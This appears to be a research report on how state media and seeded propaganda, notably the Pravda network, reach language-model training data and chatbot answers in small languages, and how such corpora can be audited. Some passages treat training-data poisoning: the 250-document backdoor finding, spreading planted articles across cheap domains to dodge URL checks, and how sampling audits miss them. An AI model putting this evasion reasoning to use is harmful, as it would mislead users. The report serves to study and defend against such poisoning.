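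Although the experiment used Chinese, it is also informative about small languages. Chinese has an enormous web, but for Llama 2 it was close to a low-resource language. A few million tokens were enough to shift a model trained on little other Chinese text. The shares Li and colleagues report imply that FineWeb2 contains roughly 12,000 Amharic pages from controlled outlets, so even a fairly small corpus contains a comparable amount of state news. However, a real developer would mix those pages into trillions of tokens, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen then.

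### The same question in two languages

If state media affects a model mainly in the language the media is written in, a chatbot should describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for other questions.

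The figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus when a language model was the judge. GPT-4o also showed a bigger gap than GPT-3.5, so scale did not solve the problem. The pattern held for 822 questions about Xi or the Communist Party that real people had asked ChatGPT, and for 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites.

Developers can easily outweigh the language of the prompt. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave more pro-China answers than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions.

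### Thirty-seven countries

In the last of the six studies, Waight and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. They selected 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language, so that one government's media policy could plausibly affect most of the text in that language. They asked two GPT and two Claude models a total of 4,941 questions about the countries' leaders, institutions and political systems, in both the national language and English. A model then judged which answer was more favourable to the country.

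For countries with little press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable than those in English. For the freest countries, the answers differed little, or the national-language ones were slightly more critical. The differences were much smaller for questions about named leaders, especially with Claude, which tends to avoid judging politicians.

The team has since repeated the audit on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the study's companion website, describes the method. Up to six models judged the answers. The original study kept questions that a model refused to answer, but the team dropped them this time. Refusal rates ranged from 2.5% for GPT-5.5 to 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

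In the newer models, press freedom and pro-government answers had a correlation of −0.89 across 38 countries, probably the original 37 plus China, which the page plots for reference. This is a very strong relationship for data of this kind, but it doesn't measure how much the answers differ, because an answer can win a comparison by being only slightly more favorable to the government.

### The small languages among the 37

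The following division of the 37 languages is a rough judgement.

| Press freedom | Countries | Clearly low-resource languages | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6 | none | none |
| Satisfactory | 5 | none | Afrikaans, Icelandic |
| Problematic | 16 | Haitian Creole, Maltese | Armenian, Georgian, Nepali |
| Difficult | 4 | Uzbek | Kazakh |
| Very serious | 6 | Tajik, Turkmen | none |

Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence where a language is underrepresented in training and largely confined to one country. They tested several measures of press freedom but don't report whether the effect grows as the amount of text shrinks.

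The table shows why this would be hard to establish from 37 countries. Three of the five clearly low-resource languages belong to the ten countries with the least press freedom, and none to the eleven with the most. If answers in Tajik and Turkmen are unusually favourable to the government, the cause could be state media, a shortage of text or both. The bottom two groups also include Vietnam, Turkey and Indonesia, whose languages have plenty of text, so low-resource languages alone probably don't produce the overall pattern.

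The selection also left out most of the languages relevant to this report. It included only languages that CLD2 could recognise and GPT-4o could translate reliably. Amharic and Khmer are each spoken mainly in one country but are missing from the list, probably because of the translation requirement. Hausa could not qualify because it is spread over several countries, and Uyghur and Tibetan could not because they are not national languages.

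A smaller study by the same team somewhat supports the idea that exclusive languages are more exposed, but it also shows how strongly English influences the models. The researchers asked three models, in 56 languages, at what age children should receive particular vaccine doses. Health ministries publish these schedules in their own languages, much as a state publishes official news. The models gave the American age more often than any other, whatever the language of the question. Even where a country's schedule differed from the American one, they gave the American answer 51% to 69% of the time.

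Among those countries, answers matched the local schedule more often when the country had a larger share of its language's speakers. The researchers estimate that GPT-4o would give the right local answer 8% of the time for a country with 60% of a language's speakers, and 17% for one with 98%. A government's text may therefore have a large influence on questions that English sources ignore, and much less on those that English text already answers. This only partly fits the experiments on invented and Persian facts, which found that little knowledge transfers between languages. The difference may arise because the vaccine audit tested much larger models and because American schedules are among the most widely repeated medical facts online.

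### Rival explanations

People in a country may sincerely think better of their government than foreigners do, and write accordingly. A model trained on their ordinary blog posts would then be more favourable to the government in the local language, even with no propaganda in its training data. The Llama experiment suggests that this explains part of the difference, since general Chinese web pages also made answers more favourable. But scripted news had a stronger effect than other state-controlled news on the same topics, so the government's scripting also seems to matter.

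Separating opinion from propaganda is harder across countries. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had GPT, Claude and Gemini models rate their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages. He subtracted the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from that with the pro-Russian ones, which gives a balance between −100 and 100. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, with balances ranging from −70 in Ukrainian to −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Across 35 countries, the balance correlated with the share of people who view Russia favourably (*r* = 0.57). Either propaganda or public opinion in the training data could produce this pattern, and the two explanations overlap because state media shapes public opinion.

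The models were more sympathetic to Russia in Sango than in Russian, where the balance was −45. The simpler explanation may be that the models understand Sango badly, since it seems unlikely that the Sango web contains more effective Russian propaganda than the Russian web does. A model that couldn't tell the statements apart would rate both sets alike and score zero, which would look like a shift towards Russia compared with −45. Anyone auditing small languages has to rule this out before attributing such a shift to the training data.

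Waight and colleagues checked for a general effect of this kind by asking about the United States and China in the 37 languages. Press freedom mostly didn't predict those answers, so the models were not just more polite in some languages. However, they were also somewhat more favourable to China in the languages of less free countries. The check doesn't rule out a subtler version of the problem, in which a model's training data contains plenty of criticism of the Turkmen government in English but none in Turkmen. Either censorship or a lack of any political text in Turkmen would cause this.

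Translation could also distort the results, because the judge always saw at least one translated answer. The judge saw each pair once in English and once in the local language. The GPT results barely differed between the two, while the Claude results were weaker in the local language. The risk is greater for the smallest languages, since a translator that is weak in Tajik may turn a pointed remark into a bland one.

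Post-training, the stage that follows pretraining, is a more serious alternative explanation. If developers do most of it in English, they may teach the model to discuss governments critically in English without changing how it discusses them in other languages. But the cross-country pattern largely held when the team used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the baseline, although Claude Sonnet was an exception with Chinese. So something peculiar to English answers can't explain the whole pattern.

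*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) examines models that process images as well as text. These models framed topics in line with the Chinese state in 16.0% of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.9% of answers to English prompts. The language effect was almost the same across model families. Training on much the same Chinese web text would explain this better than each developer's own post-training would, though the developers could also share a habit of post-training mainly in English.

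The two causes probably work together. When Waight and colleagues translated the Llama model's instructions into Chinese, the state news had a weaker effect. If laboratories do little post-training in Turkmen, more of the slant from pretraining may therefore remain in that language.

### Languages that depend on a few broadcasters

State media makes up a far larger share of the corpus in several small languages than in Chinese or Russian. Li and colleagues measured its share of all pages that remained in FineWeb2 after filtering. The last column is the product of the first two.

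| Language | Pages from state media | Share of these from controlled outlets | Pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Amharic | 6.5% | 43.7% | 2.8% |
| Pashto | 5.9% | 31.2% | 1.8% |
| Kazakh | 5.3% | 68.0% | 3.6% |

The share for Turkmen is 8.3%, mostly from controlled outlets, compared with 1.0% for Russian and 0.2% for Chinese. Somali and Tibetan are not among the 14 languages with the highest shares, but the dataset omits languages with fewer than 100,000 pages and may therefore exclude Tibetan.

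These shares probably understate the amount of official wording in the corpora, because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites. Text matching found official wording in 1.64% of the Chinese text in CulturaX, about eight times state outlets' share of the Chinese text in FineWeb2. The multiple may be different for Uyghur, because the two corpora differ and a small language has fewer websites to copy the news. In any language, the share is likely to be much higher in text on political topics than in the corpus as a whole, since much of the remaining text in small languages is scripture and encyclopedia entries.

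A corpus can depend on state media without absorbing propaganda. Nearly all of Hausa's state-media pages come from outlets that Li and colleagues rate as independent. Removing all state media would delete 7% of the Hausa corpus, including what may be some of its most reliable news. The danger for Hausa is that a handful of foreign newsrooms decide which events are reported in the language at all, and that it would lose much of its news if they closed or blocked crawlers.

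In Uyghur, the controlled outlets may contradict each other. The 2025 ratings moved the US-funded broadcasters, including Radio Free Asia, from independent to controlled. Radio Free Asia has long reported in Uyghur on China's treatment of the Uyghurs, so the 10.4% may combine Chinese state news with some of the Chinese government's harshest critics. The table doesn't show which side supplies more text, and that could determine which way a model leans.

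No study here measures how training on state media in Uyghur, Tibetan, Hausa or Somali changes a model. Li and colleagues found that state media shifts a model's answers about territorial disputes when the model retrieves it, but retrieval does not involve training. An easy first step would be to check, for languages in both datasets such as Turkmen and Kazakh, whether a larger share of controlled media correlates with more favourable answers in the 37-country audit. A proper test would need an experiment. Li and colleagues have released their articles, so a laboratory could train one model on the full Uyghur corpus and another on the same corpus without the state media, then ask both about Xinjiang.

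## Propaganda seeded for crawlers and search engines

State media articles end up in training data even when they were written only for human readers. Some publishers also seed text, meaning they publish it so that crawlers, search engines or models will pick it up. The best-documented suspect is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. If propagandists see small languages as an easy way into models, the network's choice of languages might show it.

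### The Pravda network

The Pravda network uses software to copy posts from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, translate them, and publish them on sites for particular countries or languages. It does no reporting of its own and has no connection with the Russian newspaper *Pravda*. Viginum (2024), the French government agency that tracks foreign disinformation, exposed the network under the name "Portal Kombat". In *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), based at the American think tank, linked the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025.

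The Finnish company CheckFirst collects the Pravda network's articles. Nelly P. (2026), in *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, counts 15,046,455 of them between June 2023 and 28 October 2026, on 88 sites in 47 languages. CheckFirst's previous dataset had about 7 million, but part of the increase is older articles it had missed. The network has kept publishing despite sanctions, though not at a faster rate. It published 6.8 million articles in 2025, about 18,600 a day, and 5.2 million in the first ten months of 2026, about 17,300 a day.

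The network's English site is its largest, with 2.4 million articles. The Spanish, French, German and US editions have between 0.8 and 1.1 million each. Together these five sites hold roughly two fifths of all the articles, so the network appears to favour languages with many readers over small ones, as an ordinary propaganda operation would.

### Editions in Basque, Gaelic and Māori

The network does publish in small languages, though. DFRLab found 28 sites that appeared between 3 December 2024 and 8 January 2025, including ones in Catalan, Galician, Basque, Welsh and Scottish Gaelic and one for Māori speakers in New Zealand. According to *History of the expansion of the Russian Pravda network in Spain* (2025), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, the first articles in Catalan, Basque and Galician came out in the same minute, 7:21 p.m. on 28 December, and were exact translations.

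Maldita.es notes that several of these languages belong to regions with separatist or nationalist movements, and that Spain's National Security Department believes such operations aim to deepen existing divisions. That explains the choice of Catalan and Basque better than the choice of Māori. Another explanation is that adding a language takes almost no extra time or money once the translation software is running. Neither explanation requires the operators to know anything about training-data filters.

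Maldita.es's figures give a rough estimate of how much text such a site produces. The Catalan, Basque and Galician sites and the one for Spain together published nearly 1,200 articles from 28 to 30 April 2025, when a blackout hit the country. That is about 100 articles per site per day, during their busiest period up to then.

A hypothetical small-language site publishing 50 articles a day would produce 18,250 in a year. DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* counts 257,800 articles on the main English site by April 2025. According to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 of that site's pages by November 2025, or at most 16%. Extrapolating that rate to the small-language site, Common Crawl would archive about 2,900 of its articles from that year.

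| Existing text | Documents | Network's share if Common Crawl archives 16% | Network's share if it archives everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish Gaelic Wikipedia | 16,063 | 15% | 53% |
| Māori in FineWeb2 | at least 100,000 | at most 2.8% | at most 15% |
| Icelandic in FineWeb2 | 3.0 million | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The Gaelic row overstates the share in a full corpus, because the web contains more Gaelic text than Gaelic Wikipedia alone. FineWeb2 can contain hardly any of this text, because its crawls end in 2024, when these sites were only just starting. A corpus built from newer crawls could contain much more.

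Filters probably wouldn't remove most of this propaganda. The Slovenian government's *The network of fake Pravda sites* (2025) mentions grammatical errors that suggest machine translation, but FineWeb2's rules do not check grammar. Deduplication would catch copies within one language, such as the 92.6% of articles on the site for Spain that also appear on the network's general Spanish site. It would not match the Basque or Galician versions with the Spanish ones. Linguists who read the network's Scottish Gaelic suspected that its translation software had been trained on biblical text. Language identifiers learned many rare languages from the same kind of text, so they may recognise this Gaelic more readily than the Gaelic people write on blogs.

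The articles are mostly about war and geopolitics, and there can't be much other Gaelic text about the war in Ukraine. But a model answering a Gaelic question about the war may rely on what it learned in English. Oji and colleagues found that knowledge of globally famous subjects crossed between languages best, and the war is one. Propaganda about world news therefore loses much of the advantage of being written in a small language. Invented stories about a Hebridean council might influence a model more, but the network only republishes what Russian media and Telegram channels post.

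### Readers, search engines or models

DFRLab says the network is "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of certain language models, but it is not clear that the operators set out to influence models. The sites publish far more than their visitors could read, and they give crawlers a sitemap, a file that lists a site's pages and makes them easier to collect.

The network's history suggests that search ranking was an older motive. Its founder was running news aggregators for Crimea and Russian cities about ten years before chatbots became popular, and in February 2024 Viginum listed search engine optimisation among the network's methods. Sitemaps are a normal part of this, and any site designed to rank well in Google is also easy for training-data crawlers to collect.

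The operators post the same Spanish text on two sites, often at exactly the same time. This makes more sense if they want two chances to appear in search results than if they mainly want to get into training data, because deduplication would reduce the two copies to one training document. They may now see chatbots as an additional audience, but there is little sign that they have adapted their text to the filters.

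### What Common Crawl archived

DFRLab found 37 pages from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl as of November 2024, and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab thinks the crawler had come to rank the site higher. Links from other websites may have contributed. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, reports in *Link by link* that 919 outside sites linked to the network's articles between July 2024 and July 2025, and that only 303 of them published in English.

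Some of the increase may reflect the network's move in autumn 2024 from separate domains to subdomains of news-pravda.com. DFRLab's figures appear to cover only the new domain, so they would leave out pages that Common Crawl had archived under the old ones. The move may also have made the sites easier to find, because links that used to point to many domains now led to one.

Even if all 40,000 pages were in a single monthly crawl, they would make up only about 0.004% of its English pages. DFRLab expects the distortion to be worse in other languages, where there is less competing text, but it counted only English pages.

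Wikipedia links provide a little evidence about smaller languages. CheckFirst and DFRLab found more than 1,900 links to the network's sites in 44 language editions. Most went to crimea-news.com, an early regional news site, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025). Links to the network's older sites were more prominent in the Russian, Ukrainian, Bashkir and Tatar editions. Bashkir and Tatar are minority languages of Russia, and their editors may have cited a Crimean news site in good faith. Crawlers can follow such links to the network's articles, even though the articles' text isn't copied into Wikipedia.

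Counting "Pravda" pages by name is unreliable. Brandizzi, in *The Digital Poisoners*, searched Common Crawl for 306 domains and found nearly two million documents from 2024 alone. His language breakdown excluded English because of the computing required, and about two thirds of the remaining documents were in Ukrainian or Slovak. But "pravda" means "truth" in several Slavic languages, and both Ukraine and Slovakia have well-known news outlets with "Pravda" in their names. His domain list probably included some of these outlets, since he found thousands of documents from 2013, ten years before the network opened its first "Pravda" sites. He classed only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

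This may also explain an alarming result in Brandizzi's post. He found 30 documents per million from these domains in the high-quality part of Nemotron, an NVIDIA training dataset, and only 2 per million in the low-quality part. An effective quality filter should sort the documents this way if most of them came from real newspapers.

### What Llama could recite

To test whether archived pages get into a model, DFRLab ran a memorization probe, like the one Waight and colleagues used, on Llama 3.1 405B Base. This large open model from Meta has not been trained as a chatbot, so it has not been taught to refuse or rephrase. Its training data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so DFRLab had to use text from other operations.

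| Text | What Common Crawl held | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | at least 17 captures from 2023 | almost the whole article |
| "Reliable Russian News", a site from Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | nearly 10,000 pages | nothing |
| Sites of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms that redistribute state media | pages without their text | nothing |
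| Press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary | readable text | almost the whole release |

The Glassbridge sites failed to get their articles into Common Crawl because they use scripts to load each article after a browser opens the page. Common Crawl's crawler does not run scripts, so it saved empty pages. Anyone who wants to plant text can avoid this problem by building a simpler website with the text in the page itself.

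The Doppelgänger result is harder to interpret. DFRLab takes it as a sign that archived text does not necessarily reach a model, which is plausible because Meta filters its data. But Meta may still have included some of the Doppelgänger pages, since a model can train on a page without being able to recite it. Models memorize best what they have seen many times. The RT article appeared in the archive repeatedly, and news sites often reprint press releases, but there may have been few copies of each page from a site with 10,000 pages.

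The test is good evidence that Meta trained the model on RT's text, but not that the model would tell a user that the laboratories exist. DFRLab warns that the method cannot reconstruct a model's training data, and that Llama 3.1 is about two generations behind the leading models. Newer models may well have memorized more, as Waight and colleagues found with Chinese official phrases.

DFRLab also cites the finding that 250 documents can compromise a model, but Souly and colleagues found this for inserting a backdoor, not for changing a model's answers about Ukraine.

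### Chatbots that search the web

Most of the publicity about the Pravda network concerns what chatbots tell their users. In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported that leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and given an inconclusive answer in 18.2% (The Decoder, *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*).

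Given the dates, web search is a likelier explanation for this than poisoned training data. Common Crawl did not begin archiving large numbers of pages from news-pravda.com until November 2024, by which time the chatbots in use the following March had probably finished most of their pretraining. A laboratory's own crawler might have found the sites earlier, and the claims also circulated elsewhere, but the network's pages are very unlikely to have been a large part of the training data.

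In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested whether the network had manipulated the chatbots. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 English prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. They ran each prompt four times per chatbot in each city, for a total of 416 answers. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned well-known falsehoods that reputable media had debunked, and five contained obscure details from stories on Pravda sites.

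Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Nearly all of these links came from Copilot. Four of the 34 used the link to support the claim. Most of the rest called the claim unverified or connected it with disinformation, but about a third presented the Pravda site as part of "conflicting reports".

All 34 links appeared in answers to NewsGuard's prompts or the obscure prompts, and none in answers about the well-known falsehoods. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the links better than manipulation does. A data void is a topic on which little reliable text exists, so whoever writes about it dominates the search results. A chatbot that searches for a detail mentioned only on Pravda sites will therefore retrieve those sites.

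The sample is too small to be conclusive. Repeated runs of the same prompt mostly gave matching results, so the 96 answers about well-known falsehoods, which came from three prompts, provide little more information than one answer per prompt would. The researchers describe their study as preliminary.

Data voids and manipulation can also occur together, even when a network doesn't target the voids. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas this one translates whatever its sources publish. But at 18,000 articles a day, it will fill many data voids without looking for them.

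### Events that never happened

An invented event is very often a data void, because journalists rarely report that something did not happen. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which tracks disinformation on news sites, built questions from such cases, using claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, which it had not.

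GDI evaluated 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about false or contested claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%, but Mistral more often presented it as true. Of the answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's stated it as true, or about 20% and 34% of each model's 128 answers.

When asked about Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim of its capture to Russia's defence ministry. It added that all the reports it had found came from Russian state media and that it could not find independent confirmation. This answer repeats the claim, but many readers would consider it a good one. When GDI asked the same question eight times, Mistral sometimes said it had found no evidence of the capture and sometimes stated it as fact.

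Data voids are likely to be common for questions about small places, especially in small languages. If only a propagandist has written in Hausa about a clash in a village, a search in Hausa will find only the propagandist's account. A chatbot can partly avoid this by also searching in English or French, but only if somebody has covered the clash in those languages.

### Why Latvian did better than Russian

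*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, compared languages directly. It analysed 18,263 answers about the 2026 Latvian parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search tool and Google's AI Overviews, and counted how often the answers cited sources that hostile states own or influence.

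| Language | Answers citing a hostile-state source |
|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% |
| English | 9.8% |
| Latvian | 4.0% |

Latvian had the lowest rate, even though it has far less web text than the other two languages. If languages with less web text were always easier targets, we would expect Latvian to have the highest rate.

The simplest explanation is that Russian propagandists publish little in Latvian. If an assistant searches in the language of the question, a question in Russian will lead it to Russian state media. Even the Pravda network's site for Latvia, registered in April 2024, publishes in Russian, probably to reach the country's Russian-speaking minority. Latvia also has an independent press that covers its elections in detail in Latvian. English-language media cover them much less, which might explain why the English rate was higher than the Latvian one.

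Russian-language answers about the 2026 Swedish election cited hostile-state sources 20.9% of the time, so the problem is not specific to Latvia. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues do think Latvia's Russian-language media environment made it worse there. They attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants choose sources rather than to a coordinated campaign, and the rates did not rise before the Latvian election.

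Only 1% of the hostile citations went to the Pravda network, while most went to openly Russian state media and institutions. Search tools can reach these sites as freely as training crawlers can. In *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, urges AI companies to rank state-controlled media lower.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found hostile-state sources most often on well-documented topics, which seems to contradict the data-void explanation. But they counted mostly well-known state outlets, while Alyukov and colleagues counted Pravda sites. An obscure site can rank well only on topics that others ignore, because better-known sites outrank it everywhere else. In Russian, state media are among the best-known sites, so they can appear in searches about almost any political topic.

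We therefore can't assume the Latvian result holds for Hausa or Turkmen. Latvian is an official language of the European Union and has a free press. The state controls the media in Turkmenistan, so a search in Turkmen will probably find mostly state media whatever the question. Search results in Hausa would depend heavily on a few foreign broadcasters. Who publishes news in a language may matter more for retrieval than how much text the language has.

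An answer can cite a hostile-state source and still be accurate. The answers in the Latvian study were generally factual, although they rarely identified these sources as state-affiliated. A link to a Russian ministry may even be appropriate in an answer about Russian policy.

### Why the audits disagree

Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, argue that earlier audits exaggerated the problem. Their software generates questions from documented Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news, puts them to five leading models, and evaluates the answers. Their *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) reports 6,000 questions and nearly 90,000 answers, about three per question from each model. Fewer than 10% of answers agreed with a Kremlin narrative, even when the question was about that narrative. The rate was lower for ordinary questions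 about Ukraine.

| Audit | Source of the questions | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | the Pravda network's false claims | repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | well-known and obscure false claims | confirming the claim | 5% |
| GDI | data voids | repeating the claim, with or without a caveat | 70% and 71% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin propaganda | agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | under 10% |

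The choice of questions probably explains most of the gap. GDI asked only about data voids, topics on which Kremlin-aligned sites had little competition. Its result applies to such questions and doesn't measure how often users ask them. Suppose a chatbot repeats propaganda in 70% of answers about data voids and 1% of all others. Its overall rate is 1.7% if one question in a hundred concerns a data void, and 35.5% if half do. Nobody has measured the share of questions that concern data voids in any small language, but it is presumably higher than in English.

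Results also depend on how answers are scored. NewsGuard's 2024 audit of a different Russian network, described in Axios' *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*, found that 31.75% of 570 answers repeated a claim, including 29 that did so with a disclaimer. Without those 29, the rate would have been 26.7%. Chatbot rankings also change with the measure. Greene and Shapiro found that Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin claims, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with Kremlin positions.

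Greene and Shapiro mainly blame the small size of earlier audits. A small sample makes a rate less precise, but the result is as likely to be too low as too high, and Alyukov and colleagues got 5% with only 13 prompts. If GDI asked every question eight times, its 128 answers per model came from 16 questions, and the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points. That is far too small to explain the difference between 70% and less than 10%.

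Some of the difference may come from better models. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested how AI chatbots handled false stories from China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

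### From chatbot answers to training data

None of these chatbot audits can show whether anyone has poisoned the training data in a small language. A false claim could have come from a web search instead, and a chatbot that learned a false story in training could still answer correctly by using search results.

GDI came closest to separating the two when it barred Claude from using 191 sites. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the ban and for one with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim barely changed (10 and 13 of 34). Claude could in principle have learned the claims in training, but for a supposed battle in the summer of 2026, it is much more likely that other sites had repeated the story.

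Poor answers in a small language are also weak evidence of poisoning. In another project, Greene, Shapiro and their partners asked models about voting rules in the 2026 US election, and every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish than in English. That gap can arise without anyone poisoning the Spanish data, and a model's Gaelic answers could be much worse still without poisoning.

Some small countries have begun testing models themselves. Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes how the government-sponsored Estonian Language Institute ranked dozens of models on whether they avoid taking positions on topics that Russia uses in its strategic narratives. A poor score would be a useful warning but would not show which data caused it.

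A better test for training data would turn off web search and give the model the first few words of sentences from the network's Gaelic translations. Their clumsy wording is probably unique to the network, so a model that could complete the sentences would almost certainly have trained on them. Repeating the network's claims in Gaelic is weaker evidence, because most of those claims also exist in Russian and English and the model could have learned them elsewhere.

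## Auditing a corpus that few people can read

Planted text would matter less if developers could find and remove it. The fifth premise is that they can't easily do so in a small language, because few people can read the corpus.

### Four kinds of audit

| Audit | What the auditor needs | What the audit misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading samples of the corpus | the corpus and people who know the language | rare text, and lies that the reader doesn't recognise |
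| Checking web addresses against lists of known sites | the address of every page | new sites, comments, and copies on other sites |
| Memorization probe | the model and a copy of the suspected text | text that influenced the model but that it can't recite |
| Comparing a model's answers across languages | a chatbot | the cause of any difference |

For outsiders, the first two are possible only with open datasets such as FineWeb2, which stores the address of every page.

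Checking web addresses doesn't require anyone to read the language, and it works better in a small corpus than in a large one. If an attacker put 250 articles on one new website, and the corpus already had 10,000 documents, that site would supply 2.4% of them and might well appear near the top of a list of sources. In the much larger Russian corpus, nobody would notice it. The attacker could instead spread the articles over 25 websites, for perhaps $250 to $375 a year in domain names.

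Copies are harder to deal with, because most of the official Chinese wording that Waight and colleagues found was not on known government or news sites. Ready-made lists are also likely to cover little outside English. Common Crawl publishes quality ratings for individual URLs and whole sites, but they come from GneissWeb, an English dataset.

Memorization probes, which both Waight's team and DFRLab used, can link a text to a closed model's training data. But the auditor must already have the suspected text, and models mostly reproduce text that was repeated many times in training. A probe would therefore find little if an attacker wrote 250 different articles. If a developer upsamples Hausa by repeating each document ten times, the model is more likely to memorize the planted ones, which would help the auditor as well as the attacker.

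The easiest audit is to compare a model's answers across languages. This can show that the model describes a government more favorably in one language than in another, but not whether the difference comes from planted text, ordinary opinion, post-training or a poor grasp of the language.

### How many documents to read

If a share *r* of a corpus is planted, the chance that a random sample of *n* documents contains at least one planted document is

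P = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

The table applies this to 250 planted documents.

| Documents already in the corpus | Chance in a sample of 20 | Chance in a sample of 100 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | almost 100% | 14 |
| 10,000 | 39% | 92% | 122 |
| 428,373 (Amharic in FineWeb2) | 1.2% | 5.7% | about 5,100 |
| 1 billion | 0.0005% | 0.0025% | about 12 million |

At two minutes per document, a reader would need about four hours for the 122 documents, 170 hours for the Amharic sample and 400,000 hours for the last one. A small language therefore takes far less reading time to audit than a large one.

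A clean sample does not rule out planted documents. If a reader finds nothing wrong in *n* documents, the planted share could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 100 documents, that limit is 3%, or about 300 documents in a corpus of 10,000. Souly and colleagues needed fewer than that for a simple backdoor in English.

The formula also assumes that the reader recognises a planted document. One well-written false article about an election looks like news. If readers recognise only one planted article in ten, the chance of catching any in the 10,000-document corpus falls from 92% to 22%. Some readers may become suspicious only after seeing the same odd claim several times. A sample of 100 has a 44% chance of containing three or more planted articles.

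Developers can estimate how much their readers miss by giving two people the same documents. Suppose one reader flags 20 articles, the other flags 15, and 10 articles are on both lists. The second reader caught half of what the first one found, so those 15 are probably about half of a total of 30. Together they found 25, so they probably missed about five. This works only if the readers don't confer and all the articles are about equally easy to spot. A more direct check is to add known false articles to the sample without telling the readers and count how many they catch.

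Random sampling is a poor way to find propaganda on a particular topic. In the earlier example, the web held only 50 honest Hausa articles about an election. If an attacker added 250 false ones, they would make up five sixths of the text on the election, and a search for the candidates' names would find the false articles immediately. But the auditor has to guess which topic to search for, or, for a backdoor, guess the trigger.

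### Who does the reading

The audit covering the most languages is probably Kudugunta and colleagues' 2023 audit of their own dataset, MADLAD-400. Two team members looked at 20 documents in each of 498 languages, dividing the work partly by which scripts they could read. They did not speak most of the languages. For an unfamiliar language, they searched the web for a few sentences from the documents and looked for clues to the language on the sites they found.

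They noted large amounts of Bible text in 141 languages and of Jehovah's Witnesses material in 37, and pornography in 10. They discarded 79 languages, generally because most of the text was noise or there were 20 or fewer documents. Five datasets were in the wrong language. Another six looked suspicious, so the team had speakers of those or related languages check them.

During the audit, the team also saved some text that a stricter pipeline might have discarded. They repaired characters in Burmese, Khmer and other South and Southeast Asian scripts where a sign that modifies consonants had become detached from its letter, and they converted Burmese pages from an older encoding.

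An auditor who doesn't know a language can spot broken characters and English menus in a corpus, but not a false story about a governor. This limitation applies to much of the manual inspection behind FineWeb2. Penedo and colleagues looked through corpora in more than 500 languages, but native speakers checked only a small number of them.

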